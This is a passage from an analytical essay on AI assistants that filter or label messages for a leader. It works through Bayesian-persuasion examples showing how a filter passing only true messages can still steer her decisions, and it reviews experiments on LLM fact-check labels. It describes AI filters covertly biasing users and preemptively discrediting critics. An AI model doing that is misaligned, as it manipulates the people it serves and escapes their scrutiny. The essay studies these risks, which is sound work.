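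The spread of a sender's scores might provide another clue. Scores for the strongest of ten drafts vary less than scores for ordinary letters, with a standard deviation of 0.59 instead of 1. But an honest sender's ten letters would vary this little about one time in 25, and an attacker could add variation by occasionally sending a weaker draft. Honest advocates also choose between drafts, as the inspector presumably did with his letter.

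Christiano recognised that an equally capable defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder, but not whether a message pushes surprisingly hard or good reasoning leads that way, because it hasn't seen the attacker's other samples. He thought this problem could arise only when the right conclusion depends on things other people know but you and your AI don't, or when you want to defer to a process that involves those people.

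A head of government is normally in that situation. The inspector saw equipment move overnight, and neither the leader nor her assistant was there. Officials may be able to confirm his account, in which case the assistant can rely on the records and doesn't need the statistical test.

The assistant could also write ten drafts itself by simulating what an honest inspector would say. This again relies on Dai's model of the uncompromised speaker, and Christiano accepted that in this case his proposal was basically the one Dai had described. He still thought the defender could point to what was bad about the messages instead of declaring the sender corrupted.

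### Errors that neither side can detect

Dai had a harder attack in mind, in which the attacking AI imitates a normal conversation about philosophy or what one ought to do, but chooses its words to lead the listener to a particular conclusion. The conversation might well contain a false philosophical claim, but Dai thought that neither the listener nor the listener's own AI could detect the error unless someone had solved metaphilosophy.

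Suppose a letter argues that a leader may never accept any extra risk to her own citizens for the sake of foreigners, so she should refuse a treaty that adds a small risk at home and greatly reduces the danger abroad. The letter contains no figures that an official could check. The intelligence service and the assistant both predict that it will move her by 15 points, and the service needs to know nothing more. The assistant also has to judge whether the argument is sound, because a sound argument and a clever bad one could both move her that far. Christiano's claim of equal skill is weakest here, because even if the two sides are equally good at predicting what she will believe, only the defender also has to be right about ethics.

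The proof about $X''$ doesn't solve this, because it assumes the assistant has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Real reasoners often learn from an argument that contains no new facts. The service might have studied the argument for a month, found its flaw and not mentioned it. An equally skilled assistant could probably find the flaw too, given enough time. But if nobody, including the service, has found the flaw, giving the assistant all of the attacker's knowledge doesn't help.

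*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as a process in which people can keep revising their views in response to endless new arguments, without ever knowing when they have reached a correct answer. This would make a filter for philosophical errors hard to train. A developer can collect misleading statistics along with the records that expose them, but has no comparable collection of settled moral questions.

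Christiano replied that he and Dai had been discussing different situations. He had been thinking of people who need protection while they go about their ordinary business, whereas Dai was describing people trying to work out together what is right, when some may be sabotaging the process and none can answer the question alone. Christiano hoped that humanity could postpone most of that work until after the period of rapid technological change. Until then, people could tell their assistants not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good, and could rely on carefully chosen sources for moral questions. But he worried that people would keep arguing on the internet anyway and tell their assistants not to protect them from it.

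The prime minister can't postpone the question, because she has three weeks and the treaty partly concerns how much risk she may impose on whom. She could apply Christiano's rule in part by accepting checkable facts from anyone and moral arguments only from people she has chosen. That would block the service's letter, but also the argument of a stranger who had noticed a real moral problem with the treaty.

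### Can the assistant avoid judging the argument?

In a separate discussion, another alignment researcher suggested to Dai that the assistant could warn the reader without deciding who is right. It might say that a letter looks one-sided, or that a different letter could have convinced her of the opposite, and then ask whether she still wants to read this one. The suggestion is attractive because it relies mostly on predicting a letter's effects, which an equally capable defender can do.

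Dai replied that people also fall for bad counterarguments, so persuasive ones would always exist and the warning would apply to everything. The counterarguments that her own assistant found could also mislead her. And her friends might stop sending her arguments if they feared her assistant would talk her into the opposite view.

Two years before the exchange with Christiano, Dai (2019) argued in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future probably requires correct answers to philosophical questions that people find very hard. In the discussion that followed, he named two technical approaches that seemed promising. Researchers could understand philosophical reasoning well enough for an AI to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or they could build an AI that works out what idealised versions of its users would think and uses this to undo corruption.

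Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, was more optimistic. He thought deliberate corruption of people's values was largely an incentive problem, which policy might address. To avoid accidental corruption, he thought a cautious user and an assistant that follows her wishes could hold back any potentially corrupting question until they had developed a theory of such corruption together. Dai answered that developing the theory is itself philosophical work, so an assistant that is bad at philosophy wouldn't help much. He thought developers might neglect this ability because customers pay more for technical skill. He also warned that assistants that answer to a company instead of the user would give the company "tremendous power", which would corrupt in its own way.

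More recently, others have suggested that AI systems will learn philosophical competence from the existing literature and from human ratings of their answers. They add that people would notice if a system lacked this competence and wouldn't give it power. The ratings seem to be the weak point, because raters would have to recognise errors that Dai thinks people can't reliably see. Philosophy may also have no single correct method. Someone would then have to choose which methods of changing a person's mind to endorse, and if nobody else did so before the filter went into use, the developer would choose by default.

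### How long a mistake could last

In another exchange in 2021, Dai and Christiano disagreed about how much damage bad reasoning might do. Dai guessed that people will lose well over half of the future's potential value because they fail to deliberate correctly, for instance because someone talks them into bad ideas and they ask their AIs to lock those ideas in. Christiano guessed a loss of about 20%, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. Neither had data that could settle the question. Christiano saw little evidence that societies slide backwards permanently. Dai replied that direct evidence would be hard to find and pointed to what he saw as severe backsliding in American politics at the time.

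They agreed more about the mechanism. Christiano thought the main danger among the avoidable mistakes was the ability to lock in a poor view, and he favoured restricting some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. He also accepted that building AI that tries to do what its users want doesn't solve the problem of persuasion, and he wasn't sure there was a clean solution. Groups could deliberate separately, but when they met again, each might suspect that the others had become hostile. A commenter added that small, high-trust communities could keep reasoning together but might be unable to pass on what they had learned to outsiders.

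A prime minister could lock in her own views with one standing instruction. Suppose she tells her assistant to protect her current position on deterrence from manipulation, and the assistant can't tell manipulation from a good argument she hasn't heard before. If it follows the instruction cautiously, it will block the deputy minister's letter this year and similar letters every year after. She would then rarely see an argument that might lead her to withdraw the instruction.

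## How can a filter change beliefs while passing only true messages?

If the assistant blocks the deputy minister's letter, it tells the prime minister nothing false. Her officials could check every message she reads and find no fault. Economists have worked out how far someone can steer a decision by choosing what the decision-maker learns, without lying to her. They call this Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes's rule, the rule of probability they assume she follows when she learns something new.

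*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the theory with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He must report honestly what his investigation finds, but he chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Even though she reasons perfectly, he can get her to convict 60% of defendants. The same numbers work for a treaty and a filter.

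### One true warning

Suppose the treaty has a 30% chance of being good. If it is bad, someone who knows this sends the prime minister a true warning, and if it is good, nobody does. She signs if she thinks the treaty is at least 50% likely to be good. The developer wants her to sign whether or not the treaty is good.

If 30 of 100 such treaties are good and 70 are bad, then without a filter all 70 warnings reach her, and she signs all 30 good treaties and none of the bad ones.

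Now the developer sets the filter to block 3/7 of the true warnings (43%) as manipulation. That leaves 30 of the 70 bad treaties without a warning. She therefore hears nothing about 60 treaties, of which 30 are good and 30 are bad. What she needs is a conditional probability: the chance that a treaty is good *given that* no warning has reached her. To find it, she looks only at the silent cases and asks what share of them are good:

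$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{no warning}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

One half is just enough for her to sign, so she signs all 60. The filter has doubled how often she signs, from 30% to 60%, even though she knows exactly what share of true warnings it blocks.

Her reasoning is correct. In 40 cases she is certain that the treaty is bad, and in 60 she thinks the chances are even, so her average belief that it is good is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as when she started. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint. If a rational person knows the rule, her average belief must equal her starting belief, but the right rule can spread her beliefs around that average in any way. The developer gains by making her just willing enough to sign in the cases where she signs, which leaves her certain that the treaty is bad in the cases where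 she refuses.

The filter's visible record would also look excellent, because every warning it passes is true and every treaty she refuses is bad. But she signs 30 bad treaties out of 100, so she decides correctly 70 times. She would have done just as well by throwing away her post and refusing every treaty, so the warnings are worth nothing to her even though the filter passes more than half of them.

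She does much worse if she wrongly thinks the filter never blocks a true warning. The developer can then block all 70 warnings, and she always signs because she takes silence as proof that the treaty is good. She would also always sign if she guessed that the filter blocks 10% of true warnings, because silence would then make her 30/37, or 81%, confident that the treaty is good. She signs with any guess below 3/7, because she still thinks that more than half of the silent treaties are good.

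People seem to make this kind of mistake. In the experiments in *What you see*, a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them, and many of them apparently never thought of the missing information. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong evidence that people neglect selection in an investment game where they learned from other people's outcomes.

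### Which warnings to block

Real treaties vary in quality by degrees, and the developer has to decide which flaws to hide. *Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022) studies a rule called upper censorship, which reveals the exact quality of anything below a cutoff but doesn't distinguish among things above it.

In a simple example, treaty quality runs from 0 to 100, every value is equally likely, and the prime minister signs if she expects a quality of at least 60. With full information, she signs 40% of treaties. Under upper censorship with a cutoff of 20, she learns the exact quality of any treaty below 20, but she learns only that the rest are between 20 and 100. The rest average 60, so she signs all of them, or 80% of the total. The filter passes the most alarming warnings and blocks the moderately alarming ones, so she signs treaties with a quality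 of 25 that she would have refused had she known their quality.

Kolotilin and colleagues prove that some rule of this form beats every other way of revealing information, whatever the distribution of quality, if and only if the sender's payoff is S-shaped. An S-shaped payoff rises more and more steeply with the quality she expects, up to some point, and then levels off. A developer that only wants a signature has such a payoff if it is unsure what quality she requires but thinks one value is most likely and others are less likely the further they are from it.

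The paper's main application is a government that decides which media outlets to ban. Each outlet approves of the government's policy if it meets the outlet's fixed standard and criticises it otherwise. Under the paper's conditions, the government does best by banning every outlet whose standard is above some cutoff, and it can't do better with finer tools such as adding noise or combining several outlets' reports.

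A filter could apply the same policy to the prime minister's correspondents without evaluating individual letters. It would block people who object to any treaty with a quality below 50 or 80, probably including the retired inspector, and pass letters from people who complain only when a treaty is terrible. If the treaty's quality is 40, all the remaining correspondents truthfully write that it meets their standards, so the prime minister sees unanimous approval.

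The government in this model also bans more outlets when citizens already lean its way, or when it cares less about their welfare. Similarly, the prime minister in the treaty example gets less information when she is nearly persuaded already. If she would accept an expected quality of 55 instead of 60, the cutoff drops from 20 to 10 and she signs 90% of the time.

### What the developer must know and be unable to change

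The 60% result requires the developer to fix its blocking rule in advance and keep to it. If someone at the company could step in after learning that a particular treaty was bad, he would block the warning every time. The prime minister would realise this and learn nothing from silence, so her belief would stay at 30% and she would refuse. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) explains the equivalent result for the prosecutor. If nothing binds him to an honest investigation, the judge ignores him and always acquits. Against a leader who reasons well, the developer does better by reliably passing 40 warnings than by keeping the freedom to block all 70.

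The outcome is different if good treaties leave proof, such as a clean report from a neutral inspector. A developer who could decide case by case what to let through would always pass on the proof, so the recipient would treat its absence as a bad sign. Kolotilin and colleagues note that, for a similar reason, a government that censored after seeing the facts would end up revealing them all.

A trained filter probably fits the assumption of a fixed rule better than a human censor, since the developer sets its rules before the letters arrive and may apply them to many users. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can't commit to a rule never gains more than one who can. So 60% is the maximum for the single warning, as long as she knows the rule and reasons perfectly.

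The developer also has to know how sure she needs to be. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that the standard model assumes the sender knows the receiver's preferences perfectly, though he often won't. If she needs to be 55% sure instead of 50%, a filter that blocks 3/7 of the warnings gets no signatures, because silence leaves her only 50% sure. The table shows how much a developer who knows her requirement can block.

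| Chance of a good treaty she requires | True warnings the filter can block | How often she signs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% |
| 60% | 29% | 50% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% |

Real people also don't switch from refusing to signing at an exact percentage. In *Less Rational, More Transparent*, Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026) model people who are more likely to choose an option the better it looks, but who sometimes choose the worse one. When the options look equally good, such a person signs only half the time. She would sign about 30 of the 60 silent treaties, roughly as many as with no filter, so the developer has to let more warnings through to make silence more convincing. Feng and colleagues prove that censorship is still the best form of rule for the sender, but that it should never hide more from these people than from perfectly rational ones. If the sender doesn't know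 how erratic his audience is, a suitably cautious rule still secures at least 89.96% of what he could achieve if he knew, while the rule designed for perfect reasoners may secure only 50%. Ordinary human error therefore gets the prime minister somewhat more information but leaves the developer with most of its influence.

### 180 honest arguments

A prime minister often gets many arguments that each shift her view a little, and rarely a single decisive warning. A filter can bias the combined effect of these arguments while blocking only a few of them.

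The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a belief of 75% means odds of 3. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and on this scale the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose honest people send the prime minister 90 arguments for signing and 90 against, and each shifts her log-odds by 0.1 toward its side. If she starts at 50%, where the log-odds are 0, a single argument for signing takes her only to 52.5%. All 180 cancel out and leave her at 50%.

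Now suppose the filter wrongly flags and blocks 2% of the arguments for signing and 22% of those against. Nobody need have planned this. The opponents may simply write more about what could go wrong, and the filter may treat that as an appeal to fear. On average, 88.2 arguments for signing get through and 70.2 against:

$$0.1 \times (88.2 - 70.2) = 1.8, \qquad \frac{e^{1.8}}{1 + e^{1.8}} \approx 0.86$$

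Her belief that the treaty is good has risen from 50% to about 86%. Chance affects which arguments the filter catches, but about two times in three she would end up between 80% and 90%.

The filter's overall false-positive rate is 12%, which reveals nothing about the tilt. Every filter in this table has the same overall rate.

| False positives, arguments for signing | False positives, arguments against | Her belief that the treaty is good |
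|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 50% |
| 10% | 14% | 59% |
| 7% | 17% | 71% |
| 2% | 22% | 86% |

The shift in log-odds equals the gap between the two rates, times the number of arguments on each side, times the weight of each argument. The number of arguments therefore matters as much as the gap. With 9 arguments on each side instead of 90, the filter in the bottom row would move her only to about 54%. If the filter labels arguments instead of blocking them, and she gives a labelled argument half its normal weight, she ends up at 71% instead of 86%. Experiments would have to measure how much people discount labelled messages.

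Equal false-positive rates don't guarantee a fair result either. Suppose 10 of the 90 arguments on each side are worth 0.5 and the other 80 are worth 0.05, which gives the same total as before. A filter that blocks five strong arguments against signing and five weak ones in favour has a false-positive rate of 5.6% on both sides, but it moves her to 90%.

All of this assumes that the arguments are independent, meaning that once you know whether the treaty is good, learning that one argument exists tells you nothing about which others do. Real letters often repeat each other. If the 90 arguments against signing are nine points made ten times each, and the filter blocks 22% of the letters at random, at least one copy of every point almost certainly gets through. A reader who counted each point once would lose nothing. But Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*,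 found in experiments that many people treat related signals as if they were separate, and they give the news media as a prime example of a source of such signals. A leader who did this would count 88 arguments for signing and 70 against, and would be overconfident about the treaty even if the filter had removed only repeats. A filter that blocks by content, however, might remove all ten copies of a point.

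### Correcting for the filter

A prime minister who knew both error rates could undo most of this shift. She would divide the 88.2 arguments for signing by 0.98 and the 70.2 against by 0.78, get 90 on each side, and return to 50%. She wouldn't know exactly how many letters the filter had blocked, so about a third of the time her belief would still be below 37% or above 63%, but these errors would no longer favour one side. Her average belief moved to 86% only because she didn't know the rates, whereas the filter that blocks 3/7 of warnings changes the beliefs even of someone who knows everything about its rule.

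Knowing only the overall rate would make her belief slightly less accurate. If she divided both counts by 0.88, she would estimate about 100 arguments for signing and 80 against, and her belief would move from 86% to 89%.

She might instead have other sources. In the example of 100 treaties with one warning each, suppose her ambassador independently discovers half of the bad treaties and telephones her about them. If the filter still blocks 3/7 of the warnings, she now signs 45 treaties instead of 60. But a developer who knows about the ambassador can raise the blocking rate to 6/7. The filter then blocks 60 warnings, and the ambassador tells her about half of those treaties. The other 30 bad treaties reach her without a warning, so she signs 60 again. Against such a developer, the ambassador reduces the number she signs only if he catches more than 4/7 of the bad treaties. If he catches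 80%, she signs 44 even when the filter blocks every warning. This assumes that the developer knows how many bad treaties the ambassador catches, which it might well not.

Distrusting silence more helps less than one might expect, because she already discounts it, which is why it makes her only 50% sure that a treaty is good. If she refused to sign whenever she heard nothing, she would avoid 30 bad treaties and lose 30 good ones. To gain anything, she would have to convince the developer beforehand that she needs to be, say, 75% sure. The developer would then have to pass on six out of seven warnings, and she would sign only 10 bad treaties out of 100. She would also have to keep to 75% later, when a 60% chance would seem good enough to her.

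In practice, people tend to be too trusting when others withhold information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a game in which one player could disclose private information to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many of the others weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen unless they got repeated feedback. A head of government gets very little such feedback, because she signs few major treaties and may not learn for years whether one was a mistake.

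A second filter could help a lot if its developer wants something different. A company that hoped the treaty would fail would pass on every true warning, and the prime minister would be back to signing only the 30 good treaties. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that more competition tends to increase what the receiver learns when each sender can choose almost any way of revealing information. The prime minister may not need to use both filters. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) analyses a receiver who picks one sender after they have all fixed their rules. If the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, the receiver gets the full benefit of the information.

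Wu and Ye report some laboratory evidence for this in *Competition in Persuasion*. Participants first played a version with one sender, who typically used a noisy signal, as the theory predicts, and receivers followed the sender's suggestions. Two competing senders, who revealed information publicly one after the other, disclosed more in total than a single sender did.

Two filters that are biased the same way are much less useful. If each blocks 3/7 of the warnings independently of the other, both block the same 18% of warnings, and she signs 43 treaties out of 100. But if both developers want her to sign, they could each raise their blocking rate to 65%, and she would sign 60 again. Filters built on the same underlying model might block mostly the same letters anyway.

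### Changing what she wants

In these models, the prime minister's beliefs about the treaty change, but her values don't. In a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three ways to influence what people do: changing their preferences over actions through incentives such as payments or threats, making an action easier, and providing information. Bayesian persuasion covers only the third. Even the first is different from changing what someone cares about, since a bribe just makes signing more attractive.

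The treaty example does depend on her values, though. She requires a 50% chance that the treaty is good because she thinks signing a bad treaty is as serious a mistake as refusing a good one. Suppose that over several months her filter passes many moving accounts of wars that a treaty might have prevented and few about treaties that one side broke. She might learn nothing new about this treaty, but come to see refusing a good treaty as twice as serious as signing a bad one. She would then sign at a 33% chance. The filter could then block 6/7 of the true warnings instead of 3/7, and she would sign 90% of the time instead of 60%.

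A filter cannot shift the average belief of a rational leader who knows its rule, because Bayes's rule keeps that average fixed. No comparable constraint applies to her values. In the recommender simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, the software moved users' preferences in one direction on average.

Such a change is also much harder for her to correct for. With the 180 arguments, she could divide by the two pass rates to recover the count she would have had without the filter. To do the same for her values, she would have to know how seriously she would have taken a missed peace if she had read different letters, and she couldn't work that out from the error rates.

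## What happens to people's beliefs when a machine labels a message misleading?

The assistant can show the prime minister the inspector's letter under a label such as "this message uses fear to influence you" instead of blocking it. She still gets every word, so labelling seems much milder than blocking. In the example with 180 arguments, a lopsided filter that labelled letters took her to 71% instead of 86%, but that figure depends on a guess that she gives a labelled argument half its normal weight. Philosophers disagree about whether she should discount such a letter at all. Experimenters have measured how much people discount labelled messages, mostly using news headlines.

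### A warning in advance

*Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) describes a speaker who makes a claim and warns his listener that she will later meet evidence against it, which he suggests is misleading or already accounted for. The purest example of evidential preemption by a filter would be a notice at the start of the treaty debate: "The arms lobby is recruiting retired inspectors to write to you about gaps in the annex."

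Suppose the prime minister is 80% sure that the annex is sound. Before the notice, she thinks there is a 60% chance that a retired inspector will write to complain if the annex is faulty, and a 10% chance if it is sound. One such letter would cut her confidence to 40%. Now she reads the notice and concludes that the lobby has an even chance of finding a willing inspector whatever the annex is like. That raises the two probabilities to 80% and 55%, so the letter is no longer much of a sign that anything is wrong:

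$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.55}{0.8 \times 0.55 + 0.2 \times 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

The letter moves her 7 points instead of 40, to 73%. That is the right answer if the lobby really is recruiting inspectors, but she should be at 40% if the developer invented the recruitment drive. She does the same calculation in both cases, and she can't tell from the wording of the notice which case she is in. Begby therefore thinks preemption can be used for "epistemic grooming", in which someone prepares people to resist contrary evidence in order to exploit them, but also to guide people honestly through evidence too complicated for them to assess alone.

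He argues that the listener may be rational to go along because, if she trusts a speaker enough to believe his claim, she must also trust him to have weighed the evidence properly, and the warning is part of his report on that evidence. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, disagrees. If you asked a stranger the time and he said it was 2 PM, but that other people might tell you it was 4 PM, you would trust him less. Butzer argues that a warning of disagreement is itself evidence of disagreement, so a rational listener lowers her confidence when she hears the warning and has little reason to lower it further when she encounters the disagreement. The warning leads her to take the opposing view into account earlier, but doesn't entitle her to ignore it.

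Thomas Kelly, whose objections Butzer discusses, imagines two equally expert witnesses who each warn against the other. A coin toss decides which one the listener meets first, and she would be irrational to side with a witness just for having spoken first. Begby accepts this, but says that preemption still works when she has good reason to trust one witness and knows nothing about the other. The prime minister is in roughly that position with an assistant she has used for years and an inspector she has never met. The assistant also always speaks first, because it reads her post before she does.

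Butzer seems right about a bare warning that people will disagree. But the notice about the lobby also includes a reason why they will disagree, and that reason is new information if it is true. The two philosophers also disagree less on the practical question than they seem to. Butzer accepts that a warning can rationally affect how a listener treats later testimony if she has good grounds to rank its source above the others. He says that those grounds alone justify the effect. So the prime minister needs some independent evidence of how often the assistant's warnings are correct, because the warnings can't supply it.

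### Missing voices and discredited voices

Blocking and labelling also fail in different ways. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* uses "epistemic bubble" for a network that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, and "echo chamber" for a community whose members have learned to distrust outside voices before hearing them. A bubble is easy to break. If the filter blocked the inspector's letter, the prime minister has no reason to dismiss him when he catches her at a reception, and a five-minute conversation about mobile launchers could undo the block. If she read his letter under a warning about manipulation, she may take the same conversation as more manipulation.

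Meeting the other side can even strengthen an echo chamber. When outsiders disagree as the insiders predicted, the insiders look more reliable. Suppose the assistant predicts that former officials will send the prime minister frightening letters, and ten arrive. She might reasonably trust it more. But frightened former officials would also have written if the annex were dangerous and no lobby existed, so the letters' arrival is weak evidence that the officials are manipulating her.

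Nguyen doesn't think that such distrust is always wrong. An anti-Nazi in Germany in the 1930s would have done well to believe that most people around him were untrustworthy and trying to undermine his true beliefs. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) takes a harder line, arguing that all bubbles and echo chambers are intrinsically bad for knowledge and that people who find themselves in one should try to get out. Nguyen's example seems a problem for that view as applied to a leader, since a prime minister under attack by a foreign intelligence service is better off distrusting a great many strangers. (One person with an assistant isn't an echo chamber in Nguyen's full sense, which requires a community built around shared core beliefs. Only the part about trust carries over.)

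### When the label is wrong

The best-known experiment on wrong labels from a language model is now mainly of historical interest because the model was so poor. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the headlines alone, with fact-checks written by people, with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, or with a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check.

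ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts its accuracy at 52%, about the same as guessing, if "unsure" counts as a mistake. Participants who had to read its checks believed the 4 wrongly labelled true headlines 12.75 percentage points less often than the control group (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7). They were also 9 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe the 2 false headlines it was unsure about.

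The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's checks had no significant effect on it (the estimate was −4.5 points). The human checks raised it by 18 points, almost entirely because people believed more of the true headlines. But the human checks were presumably far more accurate, so this isn't a clean comparison of people with machines. The result for wrong labels is also based on only four headlines.

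Later models are much more accurate, but people still follow them when they are wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two fact-checking chatbots built from GPT-5.1 with live web search. One had a left-wing persona and searched left-leaning news outlets, and the other had the right-wing equivalents. Each of 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed every headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In one experiment, 412 people used both bots, and in the other, 293 people chose one. The bots gave the correct verdict on 80–91% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones.

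| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both bots | Change in trust, chosen bot |
|---|---|---|
| True, labelled true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, labelled false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, labelled unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, labelled false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, labelled true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, labelled unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline therefore lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it. These numbers probably overstate the effect somewhat. No control group rated the headlines twice without talking to a bot, so some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected them to. The researchers also didn't choose at random which headlines got wrong verdicts, and those headlines may have been unusually doubtful.

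The two experiments give a rough idea of how heavily the prime minister might discount a labelled argument. Suppose 60% of people would believe the argument unlabelled. If a label lowers that by 12.75 points, the argument loses about a fifth of its weight, and the lopsided filter moves her from 50% to 59%. If trust instead starts at 3.5 on the five-point scale and drops by 0.96, the argument loses nearly two-fifths of its weight and she ends up at 67%. Both starting points are guesses, and a share of believers isn't really the same as a weight. The guess that a label removes half of an argument's weight was probably somewhat high for a single label, but even the smaller discount shifts her belief noticeably.

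### When the label is right

Correct labels mostly help, as the same table shows. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) tested fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, two AI assistants that people can call on within the social network X, in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment with AI messages tailored to each participant. Beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the messages and 0.10 without them.

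But much of a fact-checking bot's benefit comes from confirming true headlines, and a manipulation filter that only issues warnings never raises trust in an honest letter. In the earlier pile of 1,000 messages, the filter flagged 45 manipulative ones and 38 honest ones. If a correct warning lowers trust by 0.78 points and a wrong one by 0.96, as with the headlines, the warnings remove a total of about 35 points of trust from manipulators and 36 from honest senders like the inspector. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to believe a manipulator than to doubt an honest person.

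Whether a label is right is also less clear-cut than these experiments make it look. In *@Grok Is This True?*, professional fact-checkers who rated the same 100 posts from X agreed with each other only 64% of the time. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity 57.7%. The versions of Grok that developers can build into their own software agreed with the fact-checkers more often, and not significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

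### What happens to everything else in the pile

Labels can also change what people think of messages without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, start with a model of a reader who follows Bayes's rule. Suppose she thinks that half of 100 headlines are true, and that checkers examine 40% of the headlines without making mistakes. They put a warning on 20 of the 50 false headlines. Of the 80 without a warning, 50 are true, so her confidence in each headline without a warning should rise from 50% to 62.5%. This inference is sensible, but it also makes her more confident in the 30 false headlines that nobody checked.

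To test this, the researchers recruited 5,271 Americans from an online work platform in 2017. Everyone rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 invented headlines. In the treatment group, 6 of the invented ones carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Compared with the control group, the treatment group believed the tagged headlines modestly less and the untagged ones somewhat more. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in which headlines people were willing to share. It also tested a remedy, which was to tag some true headlines "TRUE". The boost for untagged headlines then disappeared and slightly reversed, because a missing tag now meant only that nobody had checked the headline.

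The danger to the prime minister depends on who gets past the filter. Of the 50 manipulative messages in the pile of 1,000, the filter misses 5, so about 0.5% of the unlabelled messages are manipulative and she is right to relax. If the intelligence service adapts and 35 get through, the share rises to 3.7%. She can't see the change, so she will give the service's letters the same extra trust as everyone else's, even though the ones that get through will tend to be the most skilful.

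Warnings might also make people suspicious of everything. Survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues, cited in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), found that fact-checks, media-literacy training and news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false information but also made factual information less credible. Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish between someone getting better at telling true from false and just becoming readier to say "false".

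The difference is easy to miss if a study tests only false items. Suppose the prime minister trusts 80% of honest letters and 40% of manipulative ones, and after a month of warnings she trusts 70% and 30%. The gap is still 40 points, so she is no better at telling them apart, even though rejecting more manipulative letters looks like success. In a pile of 950 honest letters and 50 manipulative ones, she now rejects 95 more honest letters and only 5 more manipulative ones.

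Most people already lean toward doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. Wack and Warren studied which posts X users doubt in practice, using a 10% sample of users' fact-check requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Grok's verdicts may be wrong, though Perplexity agreed with 84% of the "true" ones in a subsample. X's Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write under posts, can't be used to confirm that a post is accurate. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes that did so for posts in the data, but X's rules kept all of them from appearing.

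Whether warnings make unlabeled messages more or less credible may depend on how specific the warnings are. A tag on one headline can lead readers to infer that somebody checked the others, while general talk about misinformation doesn't. A filter could easily do both, with a standing notice about the arms lobby and labels on particular letters, and none of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger.

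### Whether people notice

Most participants in He and colleagues' experiments could easily tell which way each bot leaned, because the instructions listed typical sources and coloured badges marked each citation as left or right. But knowing the slant changed little. False headlines lost about as much trust whichever bot labelled them. A bot that people saw as politically distant from them was somewhat less able to persuade them that a true headline was true, but only if the headline favoured the other side.

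In the survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, on the other hand, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's checks when they knew the checks came from Grok, but this didn't happen with Perplexity. Perhaps a familiar product has a reputation that an unnamed chatbot lacks. This suggests that telling the prime minister which company wrote the filter's rules could have more effect than telling her that the rules lean one way, but one contrast between two studies is weak evidence for that.

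Noticing a slant is also different from noticing a mistake. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), participants talked to a language model that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. The people it misled rated it more informative and collaborative than the others did, and reported greater trust in AI. A developer who surveyed user satisfaction would therefore have learned nothing about whether the model was misleading people, or would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

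Corrections afterwards did reverse the effect, but the model in that experiment had presumably not warned anyone against the people who would later correct it. If the assistant has already told the prime minister that critics of its labels are part of the lobby's campaign, it has discredited their corrections in advance, and Begby and Nguyen would both expect those corrections to have less effect.

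### One leader over several years

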